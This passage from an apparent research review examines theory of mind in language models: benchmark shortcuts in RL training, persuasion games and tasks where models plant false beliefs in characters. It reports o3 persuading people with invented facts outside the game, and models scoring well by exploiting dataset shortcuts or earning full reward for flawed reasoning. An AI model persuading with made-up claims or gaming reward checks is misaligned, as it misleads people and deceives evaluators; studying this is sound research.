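Every model improved greatly on the datasets it had trained on and hardly at all on the others. On OpenToM, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, against 59.2% before training. Sarangi and Salam used about 600 OpenToM questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. With longer training, scores kept rising on the trained datasets but stayed flat on the others.

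The FANToM results are the strongest evidence against the idea that this training teaches theory of mind. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its two-choice belief questions from 27.0% to 91.5%, but made the model slightly worse at listing who knew a given piece of information. A model that had learned to track who heard which part of a conversation should have improved at both.

### Why the best score is suspicious

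The model trained on first-, second- and third-order HiToM questions did best on the fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam then trained more copies, each on questions of a single order.

| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
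| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

Training on fourth-order questions alone (what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks) nearly halved the model's score on first-order questions (what Dan thinks), though anyone who can answer the former should find the latter easy. Sarangi and Salam infer that the model had learned patterns in the story templates that become more predictive at higher orders. *Beyond Belief Nesting* audited HiToM and found that hardly any of its fourth-order questions depend on four separate events, which could be where such patterns come from.

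The simplest HiToM stories show how this could work. Five people start in one room and leave one at a time, and each sees everything that happens until they leave. However many layers a question has, the answer is where the object was when the first of the people it names left the room. That person doesn't know what happened later, and the others know this. In the pepper story, Jacob left before Lily and Lucas, when the pepper was in the blue bottle, so Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks it is there.

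A model might learn an even cruder rule, such as always naming the place where the object was when the first person left. This works whenever the question names that person. If the names are drawn at random from the five characters, the chance that it does is 20% at first order, 40% at second, 60% at third and 80% at fourth. The rule would score slightly higher than that because some characters leave without moving anything. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 53%, 73% and 86%. Sarangi and Salam didn't test this rule, so the resemblance is only suggestive, but the rule shows how a model could do better on harder questions without tracking anyone's beliefs.

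The stories themselves may also contribute to the low first-order scores. In some HiToM stories, one character privately tells another where the object is. This can change the listener's belief without changing what outsiders think the listener believes, which makes some first-order questions harder. But it can't explain why training on fourth-order questions made the model so much worse at first-order ones.

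### Training on questions that passed a shortcut check

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) began to suspect the training data when their HiToM-trained model also did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on first- and second-order ones. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, they devised a two-part check for shortcuts and applied it to eight benchmarks.

For the first part, they showed a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asked it to propose simple rules that would produce those answers. They wrote each rule as a short program and ran it on other questions from the same benchmark. A rule counted as a shortcut if it was statistically reliable and

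A − A₀ ≥ 0.2,

where A is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is the accuracy of guessing at random or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. For the second part, they measured how well surface features predicted the right option, such as its length or how many words it shared with the story.

HiToM, ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM all failed. Naming either the only room in the story or the last container mentioned correctly answered 87% of ExploreToM's questions. In HiToM, a rule based on where the object was when a certain character left the room was right for 95% of questions overall and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. Zhong and colleagues describe this character as the outermost one in the question. Read literally, that means Lucas in the pepper story and gives the wrong container, so the rule they ran may have been closer to the one about whoever left first.

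OpenToM, ToMATO and two benchmarks that include video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, passed the check for shortcuts, though Zhong and colleagues accept that it may have missed some. They trained Qwen2.5 models on each benchmark, using supervised fine-tuning on answers alone and reinforcement learning with thinking. For OpenToM and ToMATO, they also used reinforcement learning without thinking.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | RL without thinking | RL with thinking |
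|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, 3 billion parameters | 40.6 | 77.4 | 60.1 | 83.0 |
| OpenToM, 7 billion | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| ToMATO, 7 billion | 67.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| MMToM, 7 billion | 45.0 | 74.3 | not reported | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM, 7 billion | 43.3 | 75.2 | not reported | 81.1 |

Reinforcement learning with thinking did best throughout. For the 7-billion-parameter models, its lead over fine-tuning averaged about 6 points across the four datasets. As the ability view predicts, its lead on OpenToM's belief questions came entirely from second-order questions, where it scored 87.7% compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning. Both methods scored 95.0% on first-order questions.

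Reinforcement learning with thinking beats reinforcement learning without it by about 7 points on average, with leads of 10.4 points on OpenToM and 2.9 on ToMATO. Much of the OpenToM lead comes from questions about whether a character's attitude is positive, neutral or negative. Without thinking, the model scored 36% on these, barely better than guessing. On the other six question types, the lead was 5.5 points.

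These results suggest that the benefit came from practice at reasoning, not from the reward alone. On OpenToM, rewarding the model for direct answers worked less well than training it to imitate correct ones. Zhong and colleagues did not test a model fine-tuned on good worked reasoning, because a person or a stronger model would have had to write the reasoning first, and that added cost would have made the comparison less fair. Without such a model, there is no way to tell whether reinforcement learning is better than imitation when both include reasoning.

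They also tested the 7-billion-parameter models on material that differed from their training:

- **New settings.** GPT-5 rewrote OpenToM's household stories to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport, with the same underlying logic. The model trained with thinking dropped only from 89.1% to 88.2%, but the fine-tuned one dropped from 83.1% to 76.0%. On MMToM, moving from an apartment to places such as a medieval castle or outer space cost the two models 2.4 and 7.3 points.
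- **Deeper questions.** After training only on OpenToM's first-order questions, the model trained with thinking scored 74.3% on second-order ones and the fine-tuned model 65.3%, up from 45.7%. Each method achieved between 60% and 70% of the gain it had produced when the training included second-order questions.
- **Reversed facts.** GPT-5 made small edits that changed the right answer, such as turning "like" into "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell to 81.2% with thinking and to 66.0% after fine-tuning.

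The last test shows whether a model changes its answer when the facts change. If a is its accuracy before the edit and c its accuracy afterward, the share of its originally correct answers that were also correct after the edit is at least

(a + c − 1) / a.

This is a minimum because it assumes that the errors before and after the edit never fall on the same question. The minimum is 79% for the model trained with thinking and 59% for the fine-tuned one. A model that relied on a story's overall wording would do much worse, since the edits leave most of the text unchanged.

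Zhong and colleagues repeated the test of giving one model's reasoning to another, but first removed the final answer. The untrained model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7% when its prompt included the trained model's reasoning. In about half of its remaining errors, the trained model lost track of the person or object in question, for example by treating a second-order question as first-order. In about another 15%, it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option.

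### Data, size or method

Zhong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Sarangi and Salam, and model size can't explain the difference. Both teams used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and Zhong and colleagues also found gains at 3 billion. Their methods were similar too, since both let the model reason and rewarded only the format and the answer. But all three of Sarangi and Salam's training datasets failed the shortcut check, as did both of the sources that Lu and colleagues used.

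Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of the data by training on ExploreToM with their own methods. With thinking, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on HiToM. Sarangi and Salam had found a similar drop, from 44.4% to 37.1%. Reinforcement learning with thinking had scored highest of the three methods on every dataset that passed the check, but on ExploreToM it scored lowest, by a point or two. This explains why Lu and colleagues found no advantage over fine-tuning.

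The two studies also disagree less about transfer than their titles suggest. Most of the tests by Zhong and colleagues varied the setting or depth of questions from the same dataset. When they trained on OpenToM and tested on ToMATO, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, from 67.5% to 70.4%, compared with 22.5 points after training on ToMATO itself. The best of Sarangi and Salam's mixtures gained 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they reported as no significant improvement. OpenToM training raised the ExploreToM score by 9 points, but shortcuts could explain some of that gain. Fine-tuning on OpenToM did worse, lowering ToMATO accuracy by 10.7 points.

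Training on harder questions may transfer better. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had experts write 800 questions designed to defeat shortcuts and trained two Qwen3 models on 700 of them. They tested the models on six other benchmarks. When only the answer and format earned a reward, the average score rose from 61.4% to 73.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 68.0% for the 4-billion-parameter one.

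Much of this came from one benchmark, SimpleToM, which tests whether a model can use what somebody knows to predict what they will do. On the other five benchmarks, the larger model gained 8 points and the smaller gained less than one point. The smaller model gained 6 points on those five when Wu and colleagues also rewarded the length of its reasoning and its quality, which other models judged. So size and method matter once the questions are good enough, and the smaller model needed more guidance on how to reason.

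These results are relevant to the non-transfer view because Qwen3 had already been through general reasoning training. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7% on the six benchmarks with thinking off and 61.4% with it on, so the way of thinking it had learned from general training did not help overall on these questions. It became useful after the model was trained on a few hundred social questions. The size of the gain is uncertain, because turning thinking on had lowered the model's score on one benchmark by 10 points, and the new training may have partly reversed that drop.

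*ZenGen* (2026) describes several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on questions that follow the formats of existing benchmarks. Its largest model has 32 billion parameters, more than any model trained in the other studies. After the first stage, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% on HiToM, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (77.9%). On the team's own much broader test of social reasoning, the same model scored 47.3%, two points lower than before training, while GPT-5.5 scored 68.7%.

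The first stage raised HiToM scores most at the highest orders. At fourth order, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 22 points and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 10. The ZenGen team takes this as evidence of better recursive reasoning, but a model using HiToM's shortcuts would show the same pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model's first-order score fell by 5 points. After both stages, models of all four sizes had gained between 0.5 and 5 points on the broader test, so increasing model size did not dramatically improve transfer.

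Differences in training data therefore explain most of the disagreement. Training on better data has so far produced skills that still work when the wording, setting or depth of the questions changes, but that transfer unevenly to other kinds of questions about people.

### Writing a rule before answering

A model can infer what someone believes and still fail to use that belief when predicting what they will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap by making models write a rule before each answer. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

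Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, including BigToM, which asks about both beliefs and actions. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. A response also earned 0.5 points if it contained an if-then rule and lost 0.5 if it didn't. The results are averages across the five sizes.

| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning on answers | RL with free reasoning | RL with rules |
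|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 32.0 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| ToMi | 74.0 | 71.4 | 82.6 |
| BigToM | 82.5 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| OpenToM | 78.1 | 74.1 | 76.3 |

Overall, the models that wrote rules scored 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for those that reasoned freely, and the rules were half as long as the free reasoning. The advantage was greatest on HiToM and ToMi. On OpenToM, rules helped models with at least 3 billion parameters, but the two smallest models did better with plain fine-tuning. Three Llama models showed much the same pattern.

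However, the comparison favored the rules because only the rule-writing models had supervised training before reinforcement learning. This was a short round on up to 100 examples per benchmark, with rules written by GPT-5-mini. Without it, rules beat free reasoning by an average of only 0.8 points, and the training added about 6 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with good examples, which might have helped free reasoning too. But imitating examples wasn't enough on its own, since models that learned to write rules only that way averaged 61.4%, compared with 66.7% for models fine-tuned on answers alone.

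Oh and colleagues also gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini. Rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered its accuracy, while rules from larger models raised it, except for the 3-billion-parameter model's rules on HiToM. This suggests that the larger models' rules contained information another model could use, though sometimes that information was just the answer. In one HiToM story, the 14-billion-parameter model's rule ends by naming the right container, but one of its conditions is that Benjamin never entered the cellar, when in fact he enters it in the story's first sentence. The model still received its full reward, because the reward depended only on the format and the final answer.

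Oh and colleagues tested their models only on benchmarks they had also used for training, including HiToM and ToMi, which failed the shortcut check. Their results can't show whether the models' habit of writing rules would help with an unfamiliar kind of question.

### Transfer from mathematics and code

All these studies trained models with at most 32 billion parameters by rewarding answers to social questions. None of them shows whether training on mathematics and code improves theory of mind in the leading models, which are much larger.

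Rewarding a model for mathematics can also affect its other abilities. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on one programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended conversation, from 26.5 to 64.2. Its score on a test of graduate-level science stayed at 43.4%. The base model had not been trained as an assistant, so part of the improvement in conversation may come from learning to give a complete answer. None of the tests included questions about mental states.

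A direct test would be to ask the same frontier model certified nested-belief questions before and after its mathematics and code training, with the same limit on reasoning length each time.

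## Planning actions to change what others believe

In the belief questions discussed so far, the model only observes. Two groups of researchers have built games in which it has to change what someone else thinks or does. In one, the player persuades a target to make a particular choice. In the other, the player moves people and objects until certain characters hold certain beliefs. The best reasoning models did well when they were told the others' mental states, but OpenAI's o3 failed when it had to find them out for itself.

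### Predicting a mind and changing one

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of someone who has been stuck in traffic. It is easy to predict that this person will be angry but harder to choose how to cheer them up, because there are countless things one could say or do, and the planner has to work out how each would affect them.

*Planning with Theory of Mind* argues that this kind of planning needs a causal model, which represents beliefs and desires as the causes of what people do. It contrasts this with two simpler methods: learning statistical patterns in people's behavior, and repeating whatever has worked on people before. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "associative" for a model that only links cues to behavior.

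The associative rule that people look for things where they last saw them is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble in the standard false-belief task. But the rule doesn't include what Sally wants. Someone who wants her to open a different box could let her see the marble go into it, but this would fail if she no longer wanted the marble. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) notes that getting a person to act requires instilling both the relevant belief and the relevant desire. Removing either one is therefore enough to stop them.

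An associative model can still guide many successful actions. A salesperson can learn that discounts work without knowing why. Not knowing why matters mainly when the target is unfamiliar, because the usual methods may not work on them.

Language models can also describe the right strategy without using it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. When asked, GPT-4 answered that the players should take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played.

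### A game of selective disclosure

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader, either a person or a language model, has eight messages to persuade a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes, subtracts one for each it dislikes, and chooses the proposal with the highest total.

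The players' instructions include a sample set of effects with no values attached. Suppose these effects concern the development speed of language models, safety and public trust, and the target dislikes fast development but likes safety and trust. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A.

| Effect, and points for the target | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development speed | Lowers it: +1 | Lowers it: +1 | Raises it: −1 (target doesn't know) |
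| Safety | Lowers it: −1 (target doesn't know) | No effect: 0 | Raises it: +1 |
| Public trust | Raises it: +1 (target doesn't know) | Raises it: +1 (target doesn't know) | Raises it: +1 |
| **Total at the start** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total after two well-chosen facts** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total after all four missing facts** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At the start, the target prefers C. Revealing that A raises public trust only ties A with C, and the target keeps its earlier choice in a tie. The persuader therefore also has to reveal that C speeds up development, which lowers C's score by a point and leaves A ahead. If the persuader revealed the other two facts as well, the target would choose B. If the target had liked fast development, the fact about C would have made C more attractive, so the persuader can't choose what to reveal without knowing the target's values.

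Moore and colleagues generated their games with a program that ensures that, in every game, the persuader loses if they say nothing, say everything, or talk only about the preferred proposal.

The target in the first experiments was a simple bot. It answered truthfully when asked about its values or knowledge, but it never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader saw the target's values and knowledge from the start and could win with a single message. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask the target for this information.

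A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely wins. Two of the nine facts are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. After n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the chance of having revealed both needed facts and neither harmful one is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that both needed facts turn up among the remaining seven. P peaks at 7.5% with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold of 10% for the experiments with the bot.

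### Using a known mind and discovering an unknown one

In the 2025 study, 124 people played about 200 games in each condition, and several language models played the same kinds of games. The 2026 study had o3 play about 200 games per condition and compared its results with the same human results.

| Success against the bot (%) | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 29 |
| o1-preview | 78 | 10 to 18 |
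| DeepSeek-R1 | About 70 | Similar to o1-preview |
| GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models | 20 or less | Similar to o1-preview |
| o3 | 65 | 6 |

The score for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, is given as a range because two comparisons in the 2025 paper imply different scores. Neither its result nor o3's was significantly above the 10% threshold.

When the target's mind was revealed, the reasoning models outscored the ordinary ones by 50 points or more, but this advantage disappeared in the hidden condition. This comparison is the closest either study comes to measuring the effect of extended thinking. The instructions asked every language model to write up to 300 characters of reasoning before each message, which left an ordinary model little room to compare the totals for several possible disclosures. The reasoning models could also think at length on their own. But they were different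 models with different training, so the gap can't be credited to thinking alone.

The messages show why o1-preview lost. It revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, while people revealed 0.5 and asked more questions. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, and no language model did so in more than 23%. In about an eighth of the hidden games, o1-preview revealed so much that the target settled permanently on the wrong proposal. People's success rate rose from zero after the first message to 20% after the third and 29% by the end, whereas the language models did about as well with one message as with eight.

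Moore and colleagues then changed the hidden game to see what o1-preview was missing. A hint that it could ask the target questions did not help much. With an example of a successful game in the prompt, o1-preview won 60% of the time. When it had to pick its moves from a menu of questions about values, questions about knowledge, and disclosures, it won 80%, about as often as when the target's mind was revealed. Each variant had only 20 games, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The menu also showed the model which kinds of mental state matter, so some of the insight came from the researchers.

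Still, o1-preview could evidently carry out the whole plan once something prompted it to gather information first. The ordinary models also asked more questions in these variants, but they didn't win more often. Reasoning training seems to have helped o1-preview use the answers, but not seek them without a prompt. The ability view predicts the first result, but the second fits the non-transfer view better, since a mathematics problem usually contains all the necessary information.

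By 2026, asking too few questions was only part of the problem. In the hidden condition, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, not far below the human average of 6.1, but it revealed 5.3 facts, compared with a human average of 2.5. It often made its case before asking questions. In one game, it opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, and learned only later that the target bot disliked both. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was far larger than the others, but effect sizes were not part of the game, and the bot ignored the claim. By the formula above, a persuader who reveals five facts at random wins 7.4% of the time, so o3's 6% win rate is about what one would expect if its questions did not affect which facts it revealed.

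Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind and probably relies on an associative model of other people. The hidden condition supports the first claim well, but the second is harder to reconcile with o3's success in the revealed condition. The target's values and missing facts changed from game to game, so o3 couldn't have memorized which facts persuade which targets. It had to work out how a disclosure would change a particular target's choice. Moore and colleagues reply that o3 could have matched facts to preferences using the rule that people choose what suits them best. But that rule is a complete and correct causal model of the target bot. o3 lacked a way of noticing that it didn't yet know enough to apply the rule.

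They accept that poor multi-step planning, poor tracking of what had been said, or unfamiliarity with such an uncooperative partner could also explain the failure. People could also learn from earlier games, and some learned how to win after the first of up to five, whereas o3 started each game with no memory of the others. The bot relied on GPT-4o to recognize questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages from all the experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of 34 disclosures and 3 of 17 questions. These errors affected human persuaders as well, so they are unlikely to explain why o3 did so much worse.

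### Persuading people

The next two experiments replaced the bot with people. In the second, the targets role-played assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. In this experiment, "revealed" meant that the persuader saw the target's survey answers.

| Success with human targets | o3 | Human persuaders |
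|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, revealed | 66% of 35 games | 35% of 62 games |
| Assigned values, hidden | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 games |
| Own values, revealed | 94% of 18 games | 54% of 48 games |
| Own values, hidden | 43% of 23 games | 37% of 57 games |

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the model that almost never persuaded the bot in the hidden condition persuaded about half of the people. It also did better than human persuaders in all four comparisons, although the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. An earlier abstract stated that language models outperformed human persuaders in every condition, but the revised version makes the narrower claim.

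These numbers exclude games in which the target's choice before any discussion was not the best one by the target's own values. This rule removed 182 games from the second experiment and 224 from the third, including more than 70% of o3's completed games in the third. When the researchers put these games back, o3 still led in the revealed conditions. Its lead in the third experiment's hidden condition also became significant, but there was no longer a large gap between its own revealed and hidden scores. So o3 was probably the better persuader overall, but the 94% figure is not reliable.

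### Whether o3 needed a model of its targets

From these results, Moore and colleagues infer that persuasion can succeed without a causal model of the person being persuaded. Their main evidence comes from applying the bot's decision rule to the conversations with human targets. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but the facts it disclosed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, so something other than well-chosen facts must have persuaded the people.

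How often o3 asked questions in that experiment supports the same conclusion. It asked 0.4 questions per game when the target's mind was hidden and 2.2 when it was revealed, so it asked more often when it already had the answers. A persuader trying to learn about the target would ask more when the target's mind was hidden.

But the replay is a poor test of whether the persuader had a model of the target. The facts that human persuaders disclosed would also have persuaded the bot in just 2% of the hidden games and none of the revealed ones, yet people had beaten the same bot 29% of the time in the first experiment, when only selective disclosure worked. The low replay scores show only that neither o3 nor the human persuaders relied on selective disclosure when talking to people, not that they lacked a model of the target.

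The task was also easier with human targets because people volunteered what they cared about, so a persuader could learn their values without asking. When two proposals tied, the bot kept its original choice, whereas a person could switch to the persuader's favorite without ending up worse off. In the second experiment, human targets made the same choice the bot would have made in 61% of games, a different choice that was equally good given what they had learned in 20%, and a better choice in 19%. The targets almost never lost out by being persuaded, so o3's success rate doesn't mean that it tricked them into bad decisions.

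Moore and colleagues' statistical analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 succeeded partly by flooding the conversation with information. The number of separate facts disclosed had no clear relationship with success, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success. In that experiment, o3 still had an advantage over human persuaders after adjusting for the number of facts and message length.

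The published conversations suggest another explanation. Many of o3's arguments used details that were not in the game. When a target considering proposals on ocean energy said that the health of the oceans mattered most, o3 claimed that the turbines in its preferred proposal would act as reefs and increase local biodiversity by more than 20%. This argument would not work on the bot, which counts only the listed effects, but it does depend on what the target had just said. Either an associative or a causal model could produce such a reply, the associative one by matching the stated concern to a familiar kind of argument.

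The experiments therefore show that success at persuasion is weak evidence of planning theory of mind, though o3 may still have used some model of the people it persuaded. A cleaner test would give o3 a target whose stated concerns were misleading, in a way a good listener could detect, and check whether o3 changed its arguments.

### Moving people and objects

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) introduces NCP-ExploreToM, a test without conversation. The player gets a list of beliefs that characters should hold and facts that should be true. The player can move people in and out of rooms, move objects, put them in containers, and change their properties, such as a laptop's charge. The characters always do as they are told and believe only what they have witnessed.

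In one example, Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in the reception area. The solution has three steps:

1. Put Olivia and the laptop in the break room together, so that she sees it there.
2. Send her to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

The order of actions matters, because if the laptop moves while Olivia is watching, she learns where it went. Some goals are second-order, such as making Olivia wrong about what Liam believes. A player could let both of them see the laptop go into a drawer, send Olivia out, and then move it to a cabinet in front of Liam. Olivia will still think that Liam thinks it is in the drawer.

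The researchers combined up to three such goals and set each combination in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. This gave 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief. For each task, they also wrote an ordinary question-and-answer version, which told a finished story in which the same goals had been achieved and asked about each belief and fact. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. These are the results on the 440 false-belief tasks:

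| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering | Acting only | Answering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% | 74 tasks | 62 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% | 26 | 172 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% | 26 | 222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% | 16 | 238 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% | 1 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% | 0 | 32 |
| People | 54.8% | Not tested | | |

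The four newer models scored between 77% and 84% on the questions, but their scores varied widely when they had to act. Gemini had the best score on the questions and the worst of the four on the actions, so the question scores did not predict which model could bring the beliefs about. This is the most direct evidence that answering and planning are different skills, because both versions use the same goals.

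Results from the older Haiku models support a similar conclusion. Each passed more than 85% of the 160 tasks that required only true beliefs, about as many as people did, but between them they passed just one false-belief task. A player can give a character a true belief by putting them in the room with the object, but creating a false belief also requires keeping something from them. Those models could move characters and objects but apparently could not plan around what a character would miss.

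GPT-5 passed 87.5% of the true-belief tasks, and its pass rate was only 8 points lower when it had to create a false belief. The drop was about 17 points for Sonnet 4.5 and about 35 for people. Slater and colleagues found that the number of goals affected the newer models' performance more than the order of the beliefs did. These models did about equally well on first- and second-order beliefs, but GPT-5's pass rate fell to between 60% and 70% when it had to achieve three or more goals at once.

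The human score comes from forty people from an online panel, who each tried 15 tasks once after passing two easy practice tasks. They dragged people and objects around on a screen, because participants in a pilot had done badly with a text version like the one the models used. People with more practice or a greater stake in the result might well score higher. GPT-5 was the only model clearly ahead of people, since the difference between people and Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant.

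Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's results varied more across settings than people's did. Each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, so chance alone could produce about as much variation as GPT-5 showed. This is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5's skill depends on the setting.

### Right actions and wrong answers

GPT-5 passed 74 tasks by acting even though it failed the matching questions. This seems odd, because a player who can create a belief in someone else should be able to report that belief. Slater and colleagues write that their results do not explain this, but they suggest that training models to work as agents may have made them better at tasks presented in that form.

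Much of the pattern could come from occasional errors on single questions. A task that combines two goals can have five questions, and a model fails the whole set if it gets one wrong. A model that answered each question correctly 95% of the time would pass all five 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, which is almost exactly GPT-5's score.

If its failures on the two versions were unrelated, the expected number of tasks passed only by acting would be

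440 × 0.795 × 0.232 = 81,

where 0.232 is the share of question sets it failed. The actual number was 74. GPT-5 passed the action version of 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of the others. So a failure on the questions usually didn't mean that GPT-5 was unable to understand the beliefs involved.

The action version may also be easier in one respect, because a player can choose a simple route to the goal, such as sending a character to an empty room until everything is in place. A reader has to follow whatever story the researchers supply. But the other models had the same freedom and did far worse at acting than at answering. GPT-5 was evidently much better at using that freedom, and agent training remains a plausible reason.

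This result is consistent with o3's failure in the hidden condition of MindGames, because in NCP-ExploreToM the player knows what every character has seen, the rules for forming beliefs are explicit, and nobody has secret preferences. The comparable MindGames result is o3's 65% in the revealed condition. GPT-5 showed it could plan several steps ahead to produce a belief, but it didn't have to discover what someone already thought or wanted.

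### The missing comparison

Neither study ran the same model with thinking on and off. MindGames used o3 at its default settings. Slater and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per step and did not vary the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, yet it passed fewer than half as many false-belief tasks as GPT-5, so reasoning training alone doesn't guarantee skill at this kind of planning.

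A useful experiment would run one current model in both MindGames conditions at several thinking budgets, recording the success rate and how much the model found out about the target before disclosing its first fact. If more thinking raised the score only in the revealed condition, it would be helping with the calculation. If it also made the model ask questions before arguing, it would be helping with the step where o1-preview and o3 failed.

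Neither game appears to have published results for models released in 2026. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in August and September 2025, and o3 was released in April of that year. Models now do many long tasks that require looking things up before acting. That practice could have taught them to question a target first, but whether it has is unknown.

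## Depth of reasoning about opponents in games

In MindGames and NCP-ExploreToM, only one side plans, and the other responds by simple rules. In many games, both players choose at the same time, and each must judge how far ahead the other is thinking. Recent reasoning models can follow a chain of "they expect me to expect" through ten steps with few errors. They are less reliable at working out how many steps a particular opponent takes. In several experiments, models earned more without predicting their opponents any better.

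### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The usual introduction to level-k reasoning is a guessing game. Each of many players picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and, by convention, guesses 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to guess 50, so the best guess is two-thirds of that, about 33. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33 and picks 22. In general, a level-k player guesses

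50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which approaches 0 as k grows. Zero is the game's equilibrium, because if everyone guesses it, nobody gains by changing. Experiments consistently find that most people reason at level 1 or 2 and that few get past level 3, according to Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*.

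Reasoning further doesn't always help. If everyone else is at level 1, the average is 33 and the best guess is 22. Someone who reasons all the way to the equilibrium of 0 misses by 22 and loses to all the level-1 players, who miss by only 11. The equilibrium takes more calculation to find than 22 does, but it is a worse prediction of how these opponents play.

Cognitive hierarchy models relax the assumption that players expect everyone else to be exactly one level below them. A player at level 2 might expect 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the best guess is about 27.

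Converting guesses into levels of reasoning can be misleading. Trencsenyi and colleagues had several ordinary language models play a two-player version of the guessing game and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. GPT-4o's average guess was 11.2, which converts to level 3.7, compared with 0.8 for students and 1.5 for professionals trained in game theory. But with only two players the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. No model ever chose 0, while 36% of the professionals and 10% of the students did. These people understood the game best and didn't need a theory of their opponent, but the average levels hid them. GPT-4o's explanations contained about 2.3 steps of reasoning, well below the 3.7 its guesses implied.

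### Fitting levels to choices

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, estimated levels from the choices of six ordinary models in 15 two-player games, each played for 30 rounds. In their model, a level-0 player picks at random, and a player at any higher level picks the best response to the level below, apart from occasional errors. The predicted chance that a language model takes action a is a weighted sum,

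s(a) = α₀s₀(a) + α₁s₁(a) + α₂s₂(a) + α₃s₃(a),

where sₖ(a) is the chance that a level-k player takes that action and αₖ is the weight on that level. An optimizer searches for the weights and error rates that make the recorded choices most likely. The language model's score is its average level, α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃. Adding levels above 3 hardly improved the fit.

| Average level | Baseline | Chat | Memory | Chat and memory |
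|---|---|---|---|---|
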